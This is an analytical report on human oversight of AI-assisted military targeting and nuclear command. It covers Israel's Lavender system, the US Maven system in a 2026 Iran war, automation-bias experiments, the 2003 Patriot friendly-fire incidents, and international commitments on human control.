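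Abraham had earlier reported on the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, summarised claims that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically" and that a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerts the army when a listed person comes home, often to his family. If that is accurate, the timing of a strike could matter as much for civilians as the choice of target, and an officer who checks only the name would miss the risk created by the timing.

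The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the army said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently and check it against the law. A few days later, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations (UPI, 2024). Vision of Humanity, a site run by an Australian think tank, describes two reported levels of approval, in which an analyst decides whether something qualifies as a target and a more senior intelligence officer can then confirm the strike.

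The army acknowledges that Lavender exists and helps prepare information about suspected militants. The scores, the 37,000 names, the error rate and the 20 seconds all come from unnamed officers. The army and these officers disagree most about how people used the output, and nobody outside the army can check this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, makes the same point, although its author thinks the evidence suggests that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

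The dispute over whether Lavender is AI matters less than it might seem, because a plain database that links the wrong phone to a man can mislead an officer just as badly as a machine-learning model can.

### Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

The American evidence is different because named officials have publicly praised the speed of their systems. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. The current version, the Maven Smart System, is software from the American company Palantir. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that the system combines satellite images, sensor data, intelligence and troop positions, and presents commanders with options for a strike. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots.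 By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users in the Defense Department, according to an official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency responsible for Maven's image analysis, said that Maven could support 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. He also said that a team of 20 had outperformed the targeting cell of 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

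Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning for the roughly 1,000 targets struck in the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had since planned for twice as many in two weeks. Even if that person worked twelve hours every day, this leaves five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product and probably counted only part of the work, but he presented the figure as a success.

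The war in Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Democracy Now! broadcast remarks in which Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that the tools could cut processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

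The most specific official statement comes from a lawsuit about a power plant that supplies the data centres of Elon Musk's company xAI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a federal court in June that Maven workflows had enabled American forces to send over 2,000 munitions to "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", as Gungor (2026) reported in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*. Stanley credited a government version of Grok, xAI's language model. The government wanted the court to dismiss the case, so he had a reason to stress how much the Pentagon depends on Grok.

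Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) noted that Stanley did not explain how operators had used Grok in combat, and Common Dreams pointed out that he identified none of the 2,000 targets. Newsmax had reported in April that Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model and that xAI was one of several candidates to replace it. In September the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Both models may have been running in the spring. The public record doesn't establish which model did what, or whether either influenced the choice of a particular target.

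A high rate of strikes also doesn't prove that reviews were hasty. Air bases and missile factories stay in one place for years, and American planners had probably examined many of them long before the war. The risk with such targets is outdated information.

Unnamed sources blamed outdated intelligence for the war's most notorious strike, on a girls' school in Minab, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The strike killed more than 170 people, mainly children, and by the end of March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. Former officials told Livingstone that people were at fault, not AI. This evidence doesn't show that software proposed the school as a target, but software may still have contributed, since a system that combines old records with new ones can make an old record look current.

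An earlier case suggests that such questions may be impossible to answer afterwards. American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2–3 February 2024. A senior technology official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that the strikes had unintentionally killed a civilian. Airwars, a group that monitors casualties, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

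Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the military gave two answers about the civilian's death. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used", and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. If the second answer is right, the first means very little, because investigators can't find signs of AI in records that don't mention it. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none has examined the technology used in choosing the target.

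### What an approval has to involve

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude software that requires human intervention, and a single click counts as intervention. The measures negotiated in Geneva therefore don't apply to targeting software even when an officer approves 480 targets a day without opening a single file.

The General Assembly's resolutions and the REAIM declarations are broad enough to cover decision support. Among them, the 2023 Call to Action comes closest to a standard for approval, with its request for oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacity. But no text states have agreed on gives the approving officer a minimum time for review, access to the underlying data or a right to refuse.

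In October 2026 Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs, dpa-AFX reported. The institute was about to open a forum that would, among other things, write a lexicon of terms that a standard would need but that are still unsettled, such as "autonomy".

Humanitarian law sets a general standard for approving attacks. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. An officer who approves a name without checking anything would find it hard to show that he met this duty, unless someone else had already checked.

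Much then depends on how much checking is feasible when software produces targets faster than people can check them. If an enemy crew is about to fire, there may not even be twelve minutes to check. But if the officer has only twelve minutes because headquarters wants 480 strikes a day, more checking was feasible and headquarters chose not to allow it. It is hard to see why a pace the army set itself should excuse poor verification. A commander could reply that a slower campaign lets the enemy move its weapons and use them later, but this argument is much weaker for fixed targets such as buildings than for mobile launchers.

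### The case for the systems

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting point first to the information that armies used to waste. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) that his forces often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. He favours AI in target selection for this reason. The unused information could have included footage of a family moving into a house that the army still listed as a weapons store.

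The documented benefits are mostly speed and the safety of an army's own people. The head of US Air Force special operations said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* says that units needed 15 to 20 minutes or more to coordinate artillery fire by hand, a delay it describes as unacceptable in modern war. A defending army that can hit a launcher before it fires again may well save civilians in the town under attack.

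Software could also protect civilians more directly. It could warn a planner that people have entered the area since the last image, recognise a hospital's emblem, or estimate what the loss of a power station would do to a water supply. Lawyers who see promise in these uses note that governments have invested mainly in finding targets faster. Protective tools would also need different training data, such as records of how past strikes harmed civilians, which many armies don't collect well.

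The little evidence on outcomes is not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars of early American use of AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced in December 2017, but this doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the extent to which individual strikes relied on Maven remains secret. Still, a military that claims such a system protects civilians should be able to show that it does, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison.

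Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software did what its supporters want. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected an approaching vehicle that American personnel had missed, according to Manson's book, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the detection was accurate but still led to the wrong decision, because nobody had established who was in the vehicle.

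Hitting more targets doesn't necessarily win a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Long target lists also make proportionality harder to judge, because commanders with 13,000 targets may struggle to say what advantage the next strike brings.

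### Proposed safeguards

In its submission to the Secretary-General, the ICRC asked that states preserve human control and judgement where people use decision-support software. Its earlier request that systems inform decisions at "human speed" is the most relevant to the hypothetical staff. For them, it would mean limiting the number of targets each officer receives, even if the software could supply ten times as many.

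A group of academic lawyers and technologists made more detailed proposals in January 2023, before the reports about Lavender. The DILEMA project's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* asks for the following:

- People should define precise criteria for identifying human targets, in line with international law. A score based on resemblance to known militants would fail this test if nobody could say which features had produced it.
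- Lawyers should review AI for targeting as they review new weapons, and armies should keep monitoring it in use. This would stop a ministry from skipping the review on the grounds that software isn't a weapon.
- Armies should judge people and software by the decisions they make together. A test of the software alone would not reveal what twelve officers miss at 480 targets a day.
- Soldiers, policymakers and developers should receive training on the limits of these systems, including automation bias.

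The DILEMA researchers also consider "meaningful human control" too narrow for decision support. They prefer "human agency", which covers how people perceive a situation, reason about it and set goals. Their reasoning fits the province example, where the officer has complete control over the strike but depends on the software for nearly everything he believes about the man. But agency is even harder to check than control.

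Neither the ICRC nor the DILEMA researchers specify how many minutes officers should spend reviewing each target, and a single figure would suit few situations. An army could find its own figure by planting known errors among the proposed targets and counting how many its officers catch at different review rates. If they caught nearly all the errors at 60 targets a day but only half at 480, the army would have a reasoned basis for a limit.

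Commanders will worry that limits on AI-assisted targeting help an opponent who has none. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want AI to replace people in targeting decisions, though the article gives no evidence for this. The objection applies mainly to safeguards that slow urgent strikes, and hardly at all to a legal review before an army adopts the software or a record of who set the threshold.

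Keeping records would take little effort, and the United States already has part of what it needs. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If that label stayed with the file until the strike, along with the score, the threshold, the reviewer's name and the time spent on review, a family that asked about a death like al-Rawi's could get an answer.

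## Whether people who supervise AI exercise judgement

If an army recorded the reviewer's name and the time spent on each target, an investigator could confirm that somebody had reviewed a strike. It is harder to tell whether the review could have stopped it. For the officer who sees a man scored 87 out of 100 as a likely member of a launch crew, that depends on the following:

- Independent information: the officer can learn something the software didn't use, for example from a new drone flight or a unit that knows the village.
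- Time: there is enough of it to get that information and think about it. The 20 seconds reported from Gaza would barely be enough to open a second file.
- Skill: the officer knows what the software tends to get wrong, and how a launch crew behaves differently from farm workers.
- Authority to refuse: a refusal stops the strike. If headquarters can pass the target to other officers until one of them approves it, the first officer has no real authority.
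- No penalty for refusing: the officer's career doesn't suffer, even if the refused target turns out to have been a real one.

One missing condition can make the others useless. An officer with a whole day but no other source can only reread the same file.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a proposal to strike a farm worker. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, for example, that refugees had entered the area.

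The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine advice even though it is better than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They write that the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system correctly showed the aircraft climbing while crew members, who were under stress, reported that it was descending.

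More reliable software can make reviewers less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 correct proposals has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

### Two experiments with aircraft

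*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten rounds, with part of the aircraft hidden.

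In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explained this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People who had failed every practice round also changed their answers more often after AI advice (more than 25% of the time) than those with a perfect score (18%).

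These differences are modest, and switching isn't the same as automation bias, since a participant who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the AI well. The results for people with low practice scores are more useful. When AI advice changed their minds, the change was for the better about half the time among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time among those with the most.

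Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
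| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Switched after advice from an extensively tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also took into account how much testing the adviser was said to have undergone, which made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under either description, so the cadets were relying on information that had no bearing on its accuracy.

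The researchers also concluded that the two groups were equally averse to correct advice, but their own counts make this doubtful. The public's 45.1% is a share of 1,592 rounds. The public played 7,020 rounds, 45% of them with AI advice, and half of those were easier rounds, which gives about 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The 45.1% therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed, so a participant who kept their answer wasn't rejecting advice.

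The cause of the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training probably helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, and they took the survey three years after the public, when many more people had used AI. The adjusted comparison controls for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, but not for the three-year gap or the difference in nationality.

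### What the experiments cannot show about combat

The experiments did not test people who were tired, frightened or under pressure from a commander to find more targets. The cadets had not yet led troops. They were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests with sergeants, more senior officers and other branches of the military.

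The study's design probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in a targeting cell. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a target list sees the software's answer first and may never form a separate view. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Armies are unlikely to buy a system that inaccurate, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people check less when a system is nearly always right.

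The main comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to check the advice. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. Officers who review intelligence often lack key details too. The experiments also measured only errors of commission. Their "AI" was a scripted recommendation, so they don't show how an officer would respond to a current language model that can answer questions and defend its proposal.

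The results show that people differ in how they use advice and that future officers don't necessarily accept whatever a machine recommends, but they don't provide an error rate in war.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as "automated operations" with human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Patriot's 2003 software followed programmed rules, but its operators had much the same job as people who supervise AI today.

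During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were supposed to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The crews shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened. As the jet began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired and killed the pilot and navigator.

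The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes:

- Defaults: the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- Training: the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms.
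- Time: the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.
- Information: the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked one set of identification codes.
- The aircraft: its identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, probably a power failure.

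The American inquiry was less critical of the crew. It concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules, and it found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news item. The two inquiries are compatible, because a crew can follow every rule and still kill two allies if the rules were written on the assumption that the software is right.

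After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again, the Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017), so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

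US Central Command gave a somewhat different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident" that the others were right. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, extra people and an extra step failed to stop the mistake.

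The Army had trained these operators to focus on ballistic missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had done so for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, noted that Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles during a campaign with some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. The board considered the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused any damage.

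The Army's own inquiry went further. In Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army had treated human factors, Hawley quotes its criticism of "rote drills" in place of "high-level judgment". The inquiry considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Tests before the war had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached operator training. Hawley put most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. (He gives the Tornado crew less than ten seconds to decide. The British figure of about one minute is probably more reliable, because the British board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.)

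American policy had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it. Hawley wrote that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". "Human-centric" could come to mean just as little, because it is no better defined and is less binding.

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in a friendly fire incident. When New Lines Magazine published *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) four days later, investigators had not explained the cause. Some sources blamed a Patriot battery and others a Kuwaiti fighter jet, so the case can't yet count as evidence about automation.

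### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 925 approved targets, of which 70, or 7.6%, are wrong. Without review, 10% would be wrong.

This reviewer can consult sources that the software didn't use. Suppose instead that the reviewer has only the software's sources. In 60 of the 100 wrong proposals the data itself is wrong, such as an old record of who lives in a house, and in the other 40 the software has misread good data. The reviewer can still catch 30% of the misreadings, which is 12. But a proposal based on a wrong record looks the same as a right one, so the reviewer rejects only 5% of these, the same rate as for right proposals, which is 3. The reviewer therefore approves 85 wrong targets.

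| Review | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| With independent sources | 30 | 45 | 925 | 7.6% |
| With the software's data only | 15 | 45 | 940 | 9.0% |
| Reviewer can't tell right from wrong | 5 | 45 | 950 | 10.0% |
| Two reviewers with independent sources | 51 | 88 | 861 | 5.7% |

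In general, let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

This is lower than *p* only if *c* is greater than *f*, so review makes the list more accurate only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of wrong proposals than of right ones. A reviewer who rejects 5% of both appears active but does not change the error rate.

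More proposals can cancel the gain from review. With 2,000 proposals and the same standard of review, 140 wrong targets would get through, compared with 100 at the old pace with no review.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training has the best support, though the evidence is mixed. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of any course. The survey of nine countries suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire, because people with a little background switched more often than people with almost none. But the survey compared different people at one point in time and didn't follow anyone through a course.

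The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but much of it taught them to trust the system. After the 2003 incidents, the Army added similar ones to the training and taught operators how to question the software's classifications. But according to Hawley, the same kinds of errors were still far too frequent when the Army tested improved software in 2006. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard. By 2017 the Army still hadn't lengthened the training substantially. Operators seem to need practice with ambiguous cases and false alarms, followed by a test of whether they catch them.

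The US Navy uses similar technology in AEGIS but with different doctrine, training and certification. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a summary of a Georgetown University study, concludes that an organisation's efforts can reduce automation bias but can't rule out accidents. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

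It is less clear that displaying a system's uncertainty helps. The cadets' response to the testing labels suggests that trained people do use such information, which is dangerous if the information is wrong. A confidence score from trials in one country may mean very little in another. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. The designs that worked best got people to check the output independently. An army could similarly have officers record their own assessment before they see the software's score, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. Neither experiment compared this order with the reverse, so the idea that it helps remains a reasonable guess.

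A second reviewer helps only if that person can make different mistakes from the first. In the example, a second reviewer with independent sources cuts the share of wrong targets to 5.7%. If both reviewers see the same file and the second also sees the first's approval, the share may stay at 7.6%. The operators who killed Lieutenant White thought they were confirming one another, which made them more certain of a false track.

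The Tornado case is the best argument for a forced delay, since new information was about to arrive and a short wait would probably have saved the aircraft. A delay adds little if the officer receives no new information during it, and crews facing real ballistic missiles may not have time to wait.

People can also come to give an extra confirmation out of habit. *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), a Military Times opinion article, describes a radiation-treatment machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one of them kept pressing the key and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

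Armies could also audit refusals to find out whether officers refuse at all and what happens to them when they do. But the number of refusals is weak evidence of judgement by itself, because someone who picked 75 proposals at random would refuse as many as the first reviewer in the example. Auditors would find that 30 of the reviewer's refusals were justified, compared with about 7 or 8 of the random ones. Checking refusals alone would still miss the 70 wrong targets that the reviewer approved, so auditors also need to check a sample of approvals or plant known errors among the proposals.

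Auditors also have to look at how an army treats both mistaken engagements and failures to engage. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he hadn't aborted the interceptor in flight, but Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. If an army rewards fast engagement for years and then punishes the one officer whose engagement went wrong, other officers learn to fear that outcome but still have no better way to judge a track.

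Some of these remedies come too late once an army has bought a system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are by then "largely fixed", and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's history supports this argument. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit. That mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, and the operators using it in 2003 could not add more.

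## Human control over nuclear weapons and strategic decisions

The United States, Britain, France and China have all promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use the weapons. Most plausible uses of AI come before that decision, while satellites, software and staff are shaping what the leader knows.

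### From warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (often shortened to NC3) are the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which nuclear weapons are warned about, decided on and ordered. The American version is the best documented, and an attack warning would pass through it in roughly five steps:

- Early warning: satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. AI could help tell a launch from a fire or a reflection.
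- Assessment: officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals mean an attack and how sure they are. AI could combine the signals with intelligence, such as reports of submarines leaving port.
- Advice: commanders brief the president and present options. AI could draft the options or predict how the enemy would respond to each one.
- Decision: the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.
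- Transmission: the president confirms his identity with a code, and staff send a short coded order to the crews, who check it and launch. AI could find a route for the order through damaged networks.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that or less. After detection and assessment, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Military planners prepare the options years earlier, in peacetime. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, counts planning and force management among the functions of nuclear command. If software helped choose the targets in those plans, it would affect the president's decision even if someone switched it off during the crisis.

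The assessment step matters because the reliability of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, an alarm means a real attack about 9% of the time. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in 100, the same alarm means a real attack about 91% of the time.

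Officers can read the same sensor data as an attack or a false alarm, depending on what they already believe about the enemy. An AI summary of intelligence reports could easily change that belief. If the summary overstated the enemy's preparations, officers might treat a false alarm as an attack even though the warning software had worked as designed.

If a second sensor, a radar with the same error rates, also raises an alarm on the quiet day, the chance of a real attack rises to 99%. This figure assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. If one AI program interprets both signals before anyone sees them, a single fault could produce both alarms.

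In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. If the system had given Petrov only a combined figure, such as "attack, 97% likely", it would have been much harder for him to check the warning against independent radar data and his own expectations.

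RSIS adds that designers have little real data to train or test AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in actual operations. An opponent could also tamper with the training data, for example to make the software ignore a particular threat.

American commanders want AI in some of the steps that precede a nuclear decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Two years later Robin Geiss, of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the margin for human judgement was narrowing "including in the nuclear domain", according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). He said that AI is entering early warning and reconnaissance, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're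 actually really losing control".

### What the promises cover

The United States, Britain and France made the most detailed promise in 2022, in a joint paper for the Review Conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. They undertook to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" these decisions covers warning, assessment and advice, and "executing" them covers transmitting them. The American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year used similar wording for presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use.

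The three governments' commitment covers only "critical" actions. They didn't list these actions, so each government can decide for itself whether sorting satellite images is one of them. They also combined "control" with "involvement", a weaker requirement that can be met by an officer who only reads a software estimate aloud to the president.

The United States included this wording in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, and asked all endorsing states to accept it. The revised version of November 2023 dropped the nuclear clause. Most of the governments invited to endorse the declaration had no nuclear weapons, and the sponsors probably didn't want a dispute over nuclear policy to discourage them from endorsing it. The 2022 wording reappeared in the Seoul REAIM document of September 2024, which China did not endorse.

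In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to make a similar promise. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* summarised the American position as keeping autonomous AI away from the decision to deploy nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the 2022 wording. China agreed to a promise of this narrower kind on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not include "informing" or "executing", which may be why China accepted it but stayed out of the Seoul document, though China may have had other reasons.

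The 2024 sentence also doesn't specify whose decision it means. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if an attack had killed its leaders. According to later accounts, sensors monitored for nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership, and a few officers in a bunker could then send the launch order. A human would still have made the final decision, but largely based on sensor data.

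In the first operative paragraph of resolution 80/23, adopted in December 2025, the General Assembly demands that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution thus covers systems as well as decisions. CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which welcomed the resolution for moving the debate past "keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions" towards how AI could cause unintended escalation.

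| Promise or request | What people must control | Steps covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France (2022) | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | All five, where critical | Each government decides what is critical |
| Political Declaration, first version (February 2023) | The same | The same | The final version has no nuclear clause |
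| REAIM, Seoul (2024) | The same | The same | Not binding; China did not endorse it |
| Biden and Xi (2024) | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision only | Everything before and after the decision |
| Resolution 80/23 (2025) | The command, control and communications systems | All five | Not binding; no definition of control or oversight |

Suppose the warning software displays "attack, 97% likely", an officer passes this on without being able to check it, and the president orders a strike. This would not breach the agreement between Biden and Xi, because a person made the decision. It would be consistent with the 2022 promise only if passing on the figure counts as human control of a critical action. Critics would have the strongest grounds to object under Resolution 80/23, since nobody could oversee the software in the time available. None of the texts requires a government to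 show the officer the satellite and radar data separately, though doing so might do more good than another assurance that the president makes the decision.

### Why nuclear-armed states did not support resolution 80/23

Mexico led the work on the resolution, starting consultations in July 2025. It sponsored the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico told the First Committee that the text would cost nothing and create no new process. Besides demanding human control, the resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm it, and asks for a common understanding and confidence-building measures within existing disarmament bodies.

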